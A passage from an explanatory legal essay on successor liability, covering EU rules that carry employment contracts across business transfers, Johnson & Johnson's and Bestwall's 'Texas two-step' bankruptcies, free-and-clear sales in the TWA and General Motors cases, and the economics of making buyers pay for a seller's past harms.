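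*Fall River* also depended on deference to the NLRB. Blackmun asked only whether the Board's rules on counting workers and early bargaining demands were reasonable, not whether they were the best reading of the statute. Lower courts must still follow the decision, but an agency would find it harder to get courts to uphold similar rules today.

### Contracts that move by themselves

EU Directive 2001/23, which member states must write into their national law, transfers each worker's contract to the new employer when a business changes hands. The new employer owes the same wages, must count past years of service where pay or notice depends on them, and is liable for wages the old employer left unpaid. The main exception is company pension schemes, which member states may leave out.

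The new employer cannot opt out. In *Rotsart de Hertaing* (1996), the European Court of Justice held that employment contracts pass to the buyer on the date of the transfer, whatever the seller and buyer intend and even if the buyer refuses to perform them. The Court held in *Daddy's Dance Hall* (1988) that workers cannot waive the protection either, even if other benefits make up for what they lose.

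The directive also does not require the buyer to have notice of an obligation. Member states may require the seller to tell the buyer what it is taking on, but an obligation passes even if the seller conceals it, so All American's denial that it knew about Baker would not have mattered. A European buyer can still demand an indemnity. If the seller hides an obligation and later cannot pay, the loss falls on the buyer rather than on the worker, who had no part in the sale.

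The new employer must also keep to the old collective agreement until it expires or another replaces it, although member states may cut this period to one year. White's worry in *Burns* about binding a company to terms it never negotiated has also had some influence in EU law. In *Alemo-Herron* (2013), a private company had taken over a London council's leisure staff, whose contracts tied their pay to national negotiations for local government. The company could not take part in those negotiations, and the Court held that it did not have to pay increases agreed there after the transfer, because that would restrict its freedom to run a business too much.

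Under the directive, the transfer cannot itself be a ground for dismissal, but an employer may still cut jobs for economic, technical or organizational reasons. It must then follow the usual law on dismissal, including any notice and compensation it requires, and cannot treat the workers as unsuccessful job applicants.

### What has to survive the transfer

The contracts move only if an "economic entity" keeps its identity, meaning an organized group of resources with an economic purpose. The Court set out how to judge this in *Spijkers* (1986). A Dutch slaughterhouse had stopped trading and had no goodwill left when another company bought the buildings and equipment. The buyer soon resumed slaughtering and took on all the employees except Mr Spijkers, an assistant manager, and one other. The Court told national judges to weigh:

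- the type of business
- whether buildings, equipment and other physical assets passed
- the value of intangible assets, such as goodwill
- whether the new employer took on most of the workers
- whether the customers passed
- how similar the activities were before and after
- how long any interruption lasted

No single factor is decisive. The list resembles the one the NLRB uses, and it shares several factors with the eight-factor pollution test. But a finding of continuity has much larger consequences in Europe, because the new employer takes on the whole contract and not just a duty to negotiate a new one.

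For a while the Court seemed willing to find a transfer in almost any change of contractor. In *Christel Schmidt* (1994) it applied the directive's predecessor to one woman who cleaned a bank branch, when the bank outsourced the cleaning. It took a narrower view in *Süzen* (1997). Ayse Süzen cleaned a school in Bonn for a contractor, which dismissed her and seven colleagues when it lost the contract to a competitor. The Court held that an activity is not the same as an entity, so losing a customer to a competitor is not a transfer unless the competitor also takes over significant assets or a major part of the workforce in numbers and skills.

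For work that needs little equipment, *Süzen* brings back the problem Douglas complained of. A new cleaning contractor that hires most of the old team inherits their employment contracts, but it may be able to avoid this by hiring none of them, so the ruling rewards the contractor that treats the existing workers worst. British law closes much of this gap with a separate rule for service contracts. If an organized team mainly serves one client, its members normally pass to the new contractor, even if that contractor didn't want them or any equipment.

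A business that depends on equipment can transfer even if the new employer takes none of the staff. In *Abler* (2003), a caterer took over the meals at a hospital in Vienna and refused to take the previous caterer's staff. The Court held that there could still be a transfer, because the new caterer used the same kitchen, which belonged to the hospital, and fed the same patients. On that reasoning, Howard Johnson would very probably have inherited all 53 contracts in Belleville despite its hiring policy, because it had bought the restaurant's equipment, leased its premises and carried on serving its customers without a break.

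The same reasoning can leave workers unprotected. In *Oy Liikenne* (2001), a company that won seven bus routes around Helsinki brought its own buses and rehired 33 of the previous operator's 45 drivers on worse terms. The Court held that a bus service could not be transferred without a significant transfer of the assets needed to run it, even though most of the drivers were the same.

### The worker's right to refuse

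A transfer under the directive binds the new employer to accept the worker and, unlike novation, doesn't need the worker's consent. In *Katsikas* (1992), an employee of a restaurant in Germany refused to work for the man who had taken it over, and the old employer dismissed him. The Court held that nobody has to work for an employer they have not freely chosen.

The value of refusing a transfer depends on national law, because the Court left each member state to decide what happens to the contract. In Germany, a worker generally has a month to object after being told of the transfer, and a worker who objects stays with the old employer. That employer may have no work left to offer and may have good grounds for dismissal. In Britain, an objection normally ends the contract without counting as a dismissal, so the worker gets no compensation unless the transfer would have made working conditions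 substantially worse. The right to refuse is most useful when the old employer is still in business and solvent.

### One contract, two new employers

A business can also go to several successors at once. Sonia Govaerts managed the cleaning of public buildings in the Belgian city of Ghent for ISS Facility Services. The city divided the work into three lots and in 2013 gave two to one new contractor and the third to another. Govaerts had worked full-time across all three. ISS said her contract had passed to the contractor with two lots, but that contractor denied it.

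In *ISS Facility Services* (C-344/18, 2020), the Court considered transferring a worker's whole contract to whichever company took over most of her work. This would have protected her but made that company pay a full-time salary for part of a job. Releasing both companies from the contract would have defeated the directive. The Court instead divided the contract between them in proportion to her tasks for each lot, so a worker in her position could end up with two part-time jobs.

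The contract can be divided between the new employers only if this doesn't worsen the worker's conditions or weaken her rights. If it can't be divided on those terms and the employment ends as a result, the new employers are considered responsible for ending it, even if she resigned. The condition may be hard to meet. Two employers can call meetings at the same hour or refuse leave in the same week, and a manager's job is harder to divide than a cleaner's shifts. But the companies that gained from the transfer bear the burden of an awkward split.

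### The insolvency exception

The automatic transfer has one large exception. Unless a member state chooses otherwise, it does not apply when the old employer is in bankruptcy or similar proceedings that a public authority supervises and that aim to liquidate the employer's assets. The exception is meant to avoid discouraging buyers from rescuing failing businesses, a concern that also helped New Nello. American bankruptcy sales can free a buyer from old claims for much the same reason.

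A liquidation can be hard to tell from a rescue that uses bankruptcy to shed staff. In a "pre-pack", the company negotiates its own sale in advance and completes it as soon as a court declares it bankrupt. Estro, the largest childcare company in the Netherlands, did this in July 2014. The buyer, a new company called Smallsteps, took over about 250 centers and offered jobs to about 2,600 of the 3,600 workers. In *Smallsteps* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the exception did not apply, because the plan was meant to keep the business going and no public authority formally supervised the people who prepared it before the bankruptcy. The workers who were not offered jobs could therefore claim that their contracts had transferred to Smallsteps.

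Five years later, in *Heiploeg* (2022), the Court accepted that a pre-pack could qualify for the exception. Heiploeg was a Dutch shrimp wholesaler with heavy losses and a large cartel fine, and its buyer kept most of the staff on worse terms. The Court held that the exception can apply if liquidation is inevitable, the main aim is to get as much as possible for the creditors, and legislation governs the preparatory stage. Litigation over the exception has continued, including *Wibra* (C-431/23), which the Court decided in April 2025.

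## Johnson and Johnson and General Motors: leaving obligations behind through bankruptcy

When an employer goes into liquidation, European law usually lets a buyer take over the business without its employment contracts. American bankruptcy law can free a business from a much wider range of obligations, including claims by people its products have injured.

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep running while it works out how to pay its creditors. As soon as the company files, an automatic stay halts lawsuits against it. The company then proposes a plan, and its creditors vote on it. If the court confirms the plan, each creditor receives what the plan provides and loses the rest of the claim. A company can also sell its whole business during the case, under a court order that protects the buyer from old claims. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried three times to use Chapter 11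 to settle claims that its baby powder caused cancer. General Motors sold its business through Chapter 11 in 2009.

### Splitting a company in Texas

J&J's consumer subsidiary sold Band-Aids, Tylenol and a baby powder made from talc. *In re LTL Management LLC* (Third Circuit, 2023) calls the subsidiary Old Consumer. Thousands of people with ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the tissue around the lungs and other organs, sued because they believed the talc contained asbestos. J&J denies this. Old Consumer won most of the trials, but one verdict, in *Ingham*, exceeded $2 billion. According to *In re Red River Talc LLC* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2025), Old Consumer had paid $3.5 billion in indemnity costs by 2021 and was spending $10 million to $20 million a month on its defense.

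In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson's consumer subsidiary, known as Old Consumer, carried out a divisional merger under Texas law, a procedure that splits one company into two or more and allocates its assets and liabilities among them. Old Consumer ceased to exist. One new company, New Consumer, received nearly all of the business, and another, LTL Management, received the talc liabilities and a few assets.

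Unlike an asset sale, a divisional merger brings in no cash for creditors to claim, and in this case the original company no longer existed, so no one could sue it. The talc claimants were now owed by LTL, a company they had never dealt with.

On those facts alone, the split would have looked like an attempt to cheat creditors, so J&J and New Consumer signed a funding agreement promising to cover LTL's bankruptcy costs and talc debts up to the value of New Consumer. Reorg (2023) puts the agreement at $61.5 billion. LTL also took over Old Consumer's promise, dating from the late 1970s, to indemnify J&J for talc claims.

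LTL then converted into a North Carolina company and filed for Chapter 11 there. J&J had created LTL two days earlier, according to McDermott's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Bankruptcy Case for Lack of Good Faith*. Lawyers call this combination of a divisional merger and a bankruptcy the Texas two-step.

J&J wanted to end the litigation permanently. Section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, which applies only to asbestos claims, lets a court send all present and future claims to a trust if at least 75% of the claimants who vote approve. Someone who used the powder in 2010 and falls ill in 2035 would have to apply to the trust instead of suing. An ordinary settlement generally cannot prevent such future lawsuits, because it binds only the people who accept it. J&J itself would stay out of bankruptcy and keep paying dividends.

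### Two dismissals in New Jersey

The North Carolina court sent the case to New Jersey, where J&J has its headquarters. A bankruptcy judge there let it continue, but the Third Circuit ordered its dismissal on 30 January 2023. Judge Thomas Ambro held that only a company in financial distress can file for Chapter 11 in good faith. Its financial problems must be serious enough to justify bankruptcy, though it need not be insolvent. LTL could draw on the funding agreement, which Ambro called "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract", so it had hardly any financial problems.

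Some of the best evidence against LTL came from its own lawyers, who said at the first hearing that $2 billion would exceed any talc liability LTL could reasonably have. The funding agreement offered about thirty times that amount. The bankruptcy judge had worried about more verdicts like *Ingham*, but the Third Circuit replied that *Ingham* was one of 49 trials before the bankruptcy and that J&J had called it unrepresentative. The court did not decide whether a divisional merger of this kind is always an abuse of bankruptcy.

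Under the ruling, the more generously a parent company backs its subsidiary's debts, the weaker the subsidiary's case for bankruptcy becomes, an awkward consequence that the judges acknowledged. J&J soon backed LTL less generously. LTL filed for bankruptcy again in April 2023, on the same day its first case formally ended. By then, new agreements had replaced the old one and required Holdco, formerly New Consumer, to fund the trust in J&J's place. Holdco had transferred the consumer business to its own parent that January. LTL offered about $8.9 billion, in present value, to settle every talc claim, with the support of law firms representing thousands of clients.

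The New Jersey bankruptcy judge dismissed this case too, in July 2023, and the Third Circuit agreed a year later. According to ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute, Ambro explained that a company facing mass injury claims can file before it runs out of money if meaningful evidence shows that it could realistically become insolvent. A remote chance of insolvency far in the future is not enough. This test is sensible, since a company that waits until it is broke may have nothing left for people who fall ill later. But it is hard to apply to a company like LTL, whose wealth depends on contracts that its parent can renegotiate.

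### The Red River vote

J&J made its third attempt in Texas and limited it to ovarian and other gynecological cancers. In June 2024, before the case began, its subsidiary asked more than 90,000 claimants to vote on a plan. A trust would receive about $8 billion over 25 years, worth about $6.45 billion in present value. The voting papers contained a promise that J&J would not carry out another divisional merger or start a third case unless 75% of the voters approved.

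By 9 August the count stood at about 70%. Ten days later the company began the split anyway, and its president apparently did not know that the vote had fallen short. LTL, by then renamed LLT, first merged into Holdco, which put the talc liabilities back in the same company as Holdco's other assets and debts. Holdco then divided into three companies. Red River Talc received the ovarian and other gynecological claims, Pecos River Talc received the mesothelioma and remaining talc claims, and New Holdco received everything else.

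The main obstacle to reaching 75% was the law firm Beasley Allen, which had voted no on behalf of more than 11,000 clients. Allen Smith, who represented the same clients jointly with the firm, also opposed the plan at first but changed sides after negotiating another $1 billion for the trust and $650 million for a separate fund. He emailed the clients on a Wednesday, gave them until Sunday to respond, and switched most of their votes to yes. Red River filed for bankruptcy in September, saying it had about 83% support.

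On 31 March 2025 Judge Christopher Lopez refused to confirm the plan and dismissed the case. Law firms had voted for tens of thousands of claimants without hearing from them or having proper authority, so he could not certify the vote. He also found that four days, including a weekend, was an unreasonably short time for women with cancer to decide how to vote.

The plan also protected too many other companies. Claimants would have had to give up their claims against hundreds of third parties even if they voted against the plan. The Supreme Court had ruled out such forced releases in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), a case about the maker of the opioid OxyContin and the family that owned it. Red River argued that its plan was different because it would pay claimants in full. Lopez disagreed because "in full" meant twice the average of J&J's past settlements, and *Ingham* had shown that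 a jury might award far more.

Red River also wanted a section 524(g) injunction covering more than 700 parties, including Kenvue, the company to which J&J had moved its consumer brands in 2023, and shops that had sold the powder. Lopez thought the trust might be able to handle a claim against Kenvue over powder that Old Consumer had sold before the 2021 split, because that liability had passed down to Red River. But it could not handle a claim over Kenvue's own later conduct, because Old Consumer had never had that liability and so could not have allocated it to anyone.

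Lopez saw little point in letting Red River correct these faults and hold another vote, as judges often do, because it had no real business or jobs to save and J&J could stop funding the case whenever it liked. But he held that settling mass injury claims is a valid purpose for a bankruptcy, and he did not adopt the Third Circuit's rule on financial distress. A solvent company with a properly run vote and narrower releases might therefore still succeed in his court.

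### The talc claims return to the courts

J&J did not appeal. Randi Ellis, the court-appointed representative of people not yet ill, asked Lopez to reconsider because she thought the dismissal would hurt their chances of payment. He refused on 17 April 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports.

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury cleared J&J over the deaths of three women from ovarian cancer after a six-week trial, according to Law360's *J&J Cleared Of Talc Liability In LA Bellwether Trial*. In July a federal judge ordered plaintiffs to show why their remaining claims should go ahead, because their witnesses could not directly link the powder to cancer. The following week J&J announced a $5.5 billion settlement of the remaining ovarian cancer lawsuits. The deal requires at least 95% of those claimants to take part, according to ABC News'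 *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight* (2026). J&J would pay up to $3 billion in 2027 and nothing more until 2028.

This is well below the $9 billion that J&J had offered through Red River, though the comparison is inexact because J&J would have paid most of the $9 billion over many years and would also have gained protection against future claims. Even so, some of the women who voted against the Red River plan may end up with less than it would have paid them.

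The settlement does not cover mesothelioma. J&J says it had already settled about 95% of the lawsuits over that disease, but others have gone to trial. By early November 2026 a Massachusetts jury had awarded $1.9 million in one. Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer* reports that the jury found J&J had caused the powder user's mesothelioma but not the user's death.

### Why Bestwall was allowed to continue

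Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, had used the same method four years before J&J. In 2017 it put the tens of thousands of asbestos claims it faced into a new company called Bestwall (Arnold, 2026, *US Supreme Court Asked To Review Bestwall’s Texas Two-Step*). Bestwall filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina, while a new Georgia-Pacific kept most of the business. Georgia-Pacific was in Texas for less than five hours, according to a press release from Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's office, *Whitehouse, Hawley, Durbin, Sykes, Gooden Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to End ‘Texas Two-Step’* (2026).

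Bestwall's case has survived mainly because North Carolina is in the Fourth Circuit, which uses a different test. Under *Carolin Corp. v. Miller* (1989), a creditor who wants a Chapter 11 case dismissed for bad faith must prove both that the company filed in bad faith and that its reorganization would be futile. Bestwall has a rich parent and can easily pay for a reorganization, so its case is not futile and can continue, even though the same kind of wealth got LTL's case dismissed in New Jersey.

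Bestwall's claimants argued that federal courts have no power over the bankruptcy of a company that can pay its debts. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument in August 2025. The majority found that the Constitution's Bankruptcy Clause does not require insolvency, and said that a company's finances could still matter at later stages, such as approval of a plan. Judge Robert King dissented because he thought the framers had understood bankruptcy as a remedy for financial failure. On 30 October the full court voted 8–6 not to rehear the case. King dissented again, calling the bankruptcy a sham (*In re Bestwall*, 2025).

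In February 2026 the same court ruled in *Herlihy v. DBMP*, which concerned the company holding the asbestos liabilities of CertainTeed, another maker of building products. Access to a rich funder does not by itself make a bankruptcy improper, according to JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC*. King dissented again, complaining that his court had become a "safe haven" for very rich companies, as *Over Dissent Again, Fourth Circuit Allows Mass Tort Reorgs Without Financial Distress* (2026) reports. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the Bestwall case on 1 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026).

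Three senators had introduced a bill in April that would change the Fourth Circuit's test for dismissing a bankruptcy case. The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Protection and Corporate Accountability in Bankruptcy Act of 2026* (2026) would let a court dismiss a case that was either futile or in bad faith, rather than only one that was both. According to Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's office, courts would also have to presume bad faith if a filing looked like a Texas two-step. They would not be able to halt lawsuits against a bankrupt company's affiliates if the company had made such a split in the previous four years. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee.

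### One forum for everyone, or a shield for the solvent

Defenders of the two-step argue that a single proceeding treats people with similar illnesses more equally than juries do. The *Ingham* plaintiffs won more than $2 billion, while most plaintiffs who went to trial got nothing. Courts also hold only about ten J&J talc trials a year, against 90,000 claims, though few of those claims would ever reach a jury because courts combine cases and companies settle. A trust can pay everyone on the same scale, usually sooner, and reserve money for people who fall ill later. The New Jersey bankruptcy judge gave reasons like these for letting LTL's first case continue, as the Third Circuit later recounted.

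Ambro answered that a sincere belief in the benefits of bankruptcy does not entitle a healthy company to use it. Bankruptcy takes away an injured person's chance to take the case to a jury, and he thought this was justified only when a company is in financial trouble. When a company cannot pay everybody, each dollar one victim collects leaves less for the others, so a court has to ration the money. LTL said it could pay every claimant in full, so rationing was unnecessary.

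Halting lawsuits by people with cancer also gives a solvent company bargaining power, because it can wait longer than they can. Lopez noted that some claimants had died during the Red River case, though he added that this would have happened in ordinary litigation too. Bestwall, the first company to use the two-step, has a worse record. In March 2026, after eight and a half years, its case had no resolution in sight, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Two-Step’ Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026). This delay makes it hard to defend the two-step as a way to pay people quickly.

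The defenders' best argument is that a well-funded trust might help people who are not ill yet. If J&J fails in 2040, money it paid to today's plaintiffs won't help someone diagnosed that year. But that supports a new law on mass claims against solvent companies, with its own safeguards, rather than the use of bankruptcy. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the owners normally keep nothing until the company has paid its creditors, and J&J's shareholders never faced that risk.

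### Selling a business free and clear

General Motors, unlike J&J, had run out of money. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its business and leave the debts behind, so GM did not need to split itself in two. Such a sale needs a judge's approval but can take place within weeks, before creditors vote on any plan.

Under section 363(f), the property can pass to the buyer "free and clear of any interest in such property". A mortgage is the simplest example. If a bankrupt company sells a factory for $10 million and a bank holds an $8 million mortgage on it, the buyer gets the factory without the mortgage. The bank's claim attaches to the sale money instead. The court can approve this if at least one of five conditions holds:

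- other law allows a sale free of the interest
- the holder of the interest consents
- the interest is a lien, and the price is more than the value of all the liens on the property
- there is a genuine dispute about whether the interest is valid
- a court could make the holder accept money in place of the interest

An injured customer or a mistreated worker less obviously has an "interest" in the company's property. The Third Circuit addressed that problem in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003). TWA filed for bankruptcy in January 2001 and sold its business to American Airlines for about $742 million. It had earlier given vouchers for free flights to about 2,000 current and former staff to settle a lawsuit over its treatment of pregnant flight attendants. The recipients wanted American to honor the vouchers. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wanted to preserve other workers'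 discrimination claims against American.

The court held that American had bought the airline free of both kinds of claim. The claims were connected to the property because they arose from running the airline, and TWA would not have employed these people without its planes and routes. The claims also met the last of the five conditions, since a court could turn the vouchers and the discrimination claims into sums of money.

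This reading stretches the word "interest". Another section of the Code, on what happens to property under a confirmed plan, refers to "claims and interests", which suggests that Congress gave the words different meanings. The court's argument about fairness between creditors is stronger. The flight attendants were unsecured creditors of TWA, like its unpaid suppliers. Letting them collect in full from American while the suppliers shared whatever remained of the sale money would have favored them over other unsecured creditors. American would also have paid less for an airline that came with their claims, leaving less money for the other creditors. If no buyer had been found, TWA would probably have closed and about 20,000 jobs would have been lost.

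### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009 with about $82 billion in assets and $173 billion in liabilities. By 10 July it had sold its business to a new company in which the US Treasury owned about 61% of the shares. New GM took the brands, the main plants and most of the workforce, while the old company, renamed Motors Liquidation, kept the unwanted factories and most of the debts. In Michigan, GM's home state, the *Turner* test might well have made such a buyer liable for injuries from the old company's cars, but a federal sale order overrides state rules on successors.

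New GM took on some obligations, including repair warranties. After objections from state attorneys general and others, it also accepted liability for accidents after the sale that involved cars the old company had built. It refused claims for earlier accidents and claims that a defect had made a car worth less. Those claimants could seek payment only from what was left of the old company.

In February 2014, New GM began recalling cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine would then cut out, and the airbags might not open in a crash. New GM set up a compensation fund, which accepted claims for 124 deaths. Crash victims and car owners also sued New GM, which asked the bankruptcy court to enforce the 2009 order against them.

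Judge Robert Gerber found that at least 24 employees of the old company had known about the defect before the sale. The company had told these owners about the sale only through newspaper notices. Gerber still held that the order barred most of their claims. He reasoned that other people had objected to the sale in 2009 and lost, so the owners would have lost too.

### What proper notice requires

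In July 2016 the Second Circuit reversed the main part of that ruling (*In re Motors Liquidation Company*). The Constitution forbids taking people's property without due process, and a legal claim counts as property. A court therefore cannot extinguish a claim unless its owner has had proper notice and a chance to object.

In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), a bank published a newspaper notice about a trust fund with many beneficiaries. The Supreme Court held that this was proper notice for beneficiaries the bank could not identify, but that the bank had to write to those whose addresses it had. Bankruptcy courts likewise require a company to send notice directly to creditors it knows about or could find with reasonable effort, and allow it to use advertisements for the rest.

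Judge Denny Chin held that the owners of cars with the faulty switch were known creditors. The old company knew or should have known about the defect, and it could have written to the owners because federal law required it to keep records of who had bought its cars. The owners did not know about the defect, so they had no reason to look for a legal notice in a newspaper or to think that it affected them.

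New GM argued that the missing letters had made no difference. Chin thought these claimants could prove otherwise, so he did not decide whether they had to. GM and the government had negotiated the sale terms under great time pressure, and had already improved them for accident victims after others objected. Millions of drivers with a newly revealed safety defect might have won something too, though nobody can know. Gerber was considering which objections would have succeeded in court, and his prediction about how he would have ruled may have been correct. But Chin was considering what the owners could have obtained by bargaining, which mattered more because the government wanted to complete the sale within weeks.

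The ruling left different kinds of claim in different positions.

| Claim against New GM | Effect of the 2009 sale order after the 2016 ruling |
|---|---|
| Crash before the sale because of the switch | Covered the claim but could not bar it, for lack of notice |
| Lower value of a car bought before the sale, because of the switch | Covered the claim but could not bar it, for lack of notice |
| Crash after the sale in a car the old company built | New GM had already agreed to take on this liability |
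| Lower value of a used car bought after the sale | Did not cover the claim, because the buyer had no connection with the old company before its bankruptcy |
| New GM's own conduct, such as concealing the defect | Did not cover the claim |

The Supreme Court declined in 2017 to review the decision. In 2020 New GM and the trust for the old company's creditors reached a $120 million settlement of the owners' claims for lost value.

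The rule can leave the buyer liable for a defect the seller kept quiet about, which can be harsh on a buyer who knew nothing. It was less harsh on New GM, because many of the people who knew about the switch had moved to the new company with their files. The rule also gives buyers a good reason to investigate what the seller knows, since the sale order may not protect them from claims over a defect the seller hid. In *Golden State*, the soft-drink case, the buyer's liability depended on whether it had notice of the claim, whereas in a free-and-clear sale the buyer's protection depends on whether the claimant had notice of the sale.

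### People nobody can notify

GM could have notified its customers directly because they already owned the cars. A company cannot write to someone its product will hurt years later, because neither the company nor that person knows yet who will be hurt.

In asbestos cases, section 524(g) requires a representative for future claimants, the role Ellis held in the J&J cases. The representative can negotiate and object, but cannot ask future claimants what they want, and only present claimants vote. Present and future claimants compete for the same money. Ellis warned Lopez that earlier trusts had paid too much to the first claimants and run short.

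Section 524(g) does not apply to cars, trucks or ladders. A federal court in New York considered a claim over a truck in *In re Grumman Olson Industries* (2012). Denise Frederico was badly hurt in 2008 when the FedEx truck she was driving hit a telephone pole. Grumman Olson had built the truck in 1994, gone bankrupt, and sold part of its business free and clear in 2003. Frederico sued the buyer in New Jersey, which follows the product-line rule. The buyer argued that the sale order barred her claim. The court held that it could not, because in 2003 she had no injury and nobody could have given her meaningful notice. She still had to prove that New Jersey law made the buyer liable.

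On that reasoning, Herbert Ray could have sued the new Alad even if it had bought the ladder business from a bankrupt seller, because he fell after the sale. The result is fair to Frederico but hard to square with *Trans World Airlines*. Someone hurt the day before a bankruptcy may collect only a small fraction of their claim from the old company, while someone hurt by the same model of truck five years later can sue a solvent buyer for the full amount. The risk of such later claims also lowers the sale price, which leaves less money for the existing victims. New GM avoided the problem by accepting liability for later accidents in Old GM's cars, which was easier with the US Treasury's backing than it would be for most buyers.

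## The economic case for and against making successors pay

Supporters and opponents of successor liability agree that a buyer will offer less for a business if it expects lawsuits over its predecessor's products, such as trucks or ladders. Supporters say the lower price makes owners pay for the dangers they created, while opponents say it can lead an owner to shut down a viable business instead of selling it.

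Suppose a ladder company is worth $20 million, and its owner plans to sell it in five years and retire. A stronger rivet would cost $300,000 and cut the chance of $100 million in injury claims from 2% to 1%. It is worth buying because it prevents $1 million of harm on average. But if the claims arrive after the sale and the buyer doesn't owe them, the owner sells for $20 million with either rivet. The weaker one saves the owner $300,000, and the people who fall off the ladders bear the loss.

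### The judgment-proof problem

The owner might refuse to buy the rivet even if no sale is expected. Lawyers call defendants judgment-proof when they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this affects people's behavior before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm just like one that causes $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

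In Shavell's model, *x* is the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. An uninsured, risk-neutral owner with only *y* to lose instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. If *y* is smaller than *L*, the owner spends too little on care. The ladder company's owner has $20 million at stake, not $100 million, so the $300,000 rivet saves the owner only $200,000 on average.

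The same gap makes dangerous businesses too attractive. A power company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. The gap also weakens the incentive to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that others would otherwise bear.

Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule because an owner who takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes a claim less likely. This gives some support to California's odd-looking decision to apply the product-line rule only to strict liability claims.

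Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that dissolving the company makes the problem worse. State law commonly lets creditors pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a dissolution, but many hazards stay hidden for much longer. An owner who sells and dissolves early enough has nothing at stake, so *y* falls to zero.

### How the price reaches the seller

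Successor liability can give the owner a reason to buy the stronger rivet after all. Carlson (1987), in *Successor Liability in Bankruptcy*, explains that a solvent buyer deducts the liability it expects to inherit from the price. With the weaker rivet, the expected claims are $2 million, so the buyer would pay $18 million for the company. With the stronger rivet, it would pay $19 million, so the owner would spend $300,000 to get $1 million more.

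A planned sale to a rich buyer gives the owner a better incentive than keeping the company would. Matheson observes in *Successor Liability* that the buyer risks its whole business, not just the part it bought. The buyer therefore has to consider the full $100 million, while the owner alone would have considered only a fifth of it.

This partly answers Judge Read's objection in *Semenetz* that suing the buyer does not make products safer. Phillips discusses similar doubts in other courts. The doubts are justified about the buyer, but the seller made the product and receives the lower price. The lower price encourages safety only if the seller expects the rule to apply and the buyer can tell a strong rivet from a weak one. A buyer that can't will take the same amount off its offer for every ladder company, and the careful owner will gain nothing. Shavell's model has the same weakness, because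 full cover removes customers' reason to be careful if insurers can't see how careful they are.

Carlson was fairly optimistic about what buyers can find out, even from a bankrupt seller, because a factory's employees know its secrets and hope the buyer will keep them on. In one large sale he had seen, they were extremely anxious to tell the buyer everything. The law firm Goodwin Procter (2013) is more cautious, because product claims may arise years after manufacture. It adds that taking on liabilities can make a deal more valuable if the buyer can reduce them in ways the seller could not. For example, a buyer with a national repair network might replace the rivets cheaply.

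The parties can also divide the risk by contract. Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* lists the usual tools, including escrows, in which a third party holds part of the price, and the seller's promise to cover later claims. These help with claims that come soon, but Hamilton (1989) warns in *Reflections on Successor Liability* that the money can run out or the promise can expire before the claims arrive.

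Sellers dislike the discount. The sponsor of the bill described in the Alaska Legislature's *House Committee Report* (2003) complained that buyers pay less when they fear unknown liabilities. Supporters of successor liability see the lower price as an intended effect of the rule.

The argument is weaker when the seller is insolvent, as TWA was, because its existing creditors then bear the discount. In one of Carlson's examples, land that would be worth $100 without burdens carries a $60 mortgage and obligations expected to cost the next owner $35, so a buyer would bid only $5. A creditor who forces a sale to collect a $15 judgment gets that $5, while the future obligations remain enforceable in full. Carlson concluded that a bankruptcy sale should normally be able to remove such obligations, as free-and-clear sales often do.

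### Selling the business in pieces

The opposing case is associated with law professor Mark Roe's article *Mergers, Acquisitions and Tort* (1984). If future claims are large and uncertain, liability that follows a whole business gives the owner a reason to break up the business.

Someone who buys a few machines at auction does not usually become a successor. According to *Successor Liability for Punitive Damages* (1990), a successor must acquire all or substantially all of the seller's manufacturing assets, so a buyer that takes only some of them in a liquidation avoids liability. An owner can therefore avoid the discount that buyers would demand for inheriting liability by selling the land to one buyer, the machines to another and the trucks to a third, and then dissolving the company.

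Suppose a business is worth $100 million as a whole and $60 million in pieces. The difference is the value of a trained workforce, working production lines and loyal customers. Its past products also have a 10% chance of leading to $500 million in claims some years after the sale, an expected cost of $50 million.

Without successor liability, a buyer pays $100 million for the factory and keeps it running, and the claimants get nothing if their claims arise. If the buyer would inherit those claims, a solvent buyer would offer only $50 million. The owner can get $60 million by selling the factory's assets separately, so the factory closes. The closure destroys $40 million of value and the workers' jobs, and the claimants still get nothing because no successor exists.

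If the chance of the claims is 4% instead of 10%, the rule works as intended. The expected cost falls to $20 million, so a buyer will pay $80 million. The owner does better by selling the business whole, and if the claims arise, a buyer rich enough to pay will owe the claimants the full $500 million.

| With successor liability and a solvent buyer | 10% chance of claims | 4% chance of claims |
|---|---|---|
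| Expected claims | $50 million | $20 million |
| Price for the whole business | $50 million | $80 million |
| Price for the pieces | $60 million | $60 million |
| What the owner does | Sells the pieces | Sells the whole |
| Value destroyed | $40 million | None |
| Paid to claimants if the claims arise | Nothing | $500 million |

The owner sells the business whole as long as the expected claims are smaller than the value a break-up would destroy, which here is $40 million. The owner therefore can't lose more than $40 million by making dangerous products, and once the expected claims pass that amount, making the products even more dangerous costs the owner nothing extra. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the owner's loss is limited by the value of keeping the business together instead of by the owner's assets.

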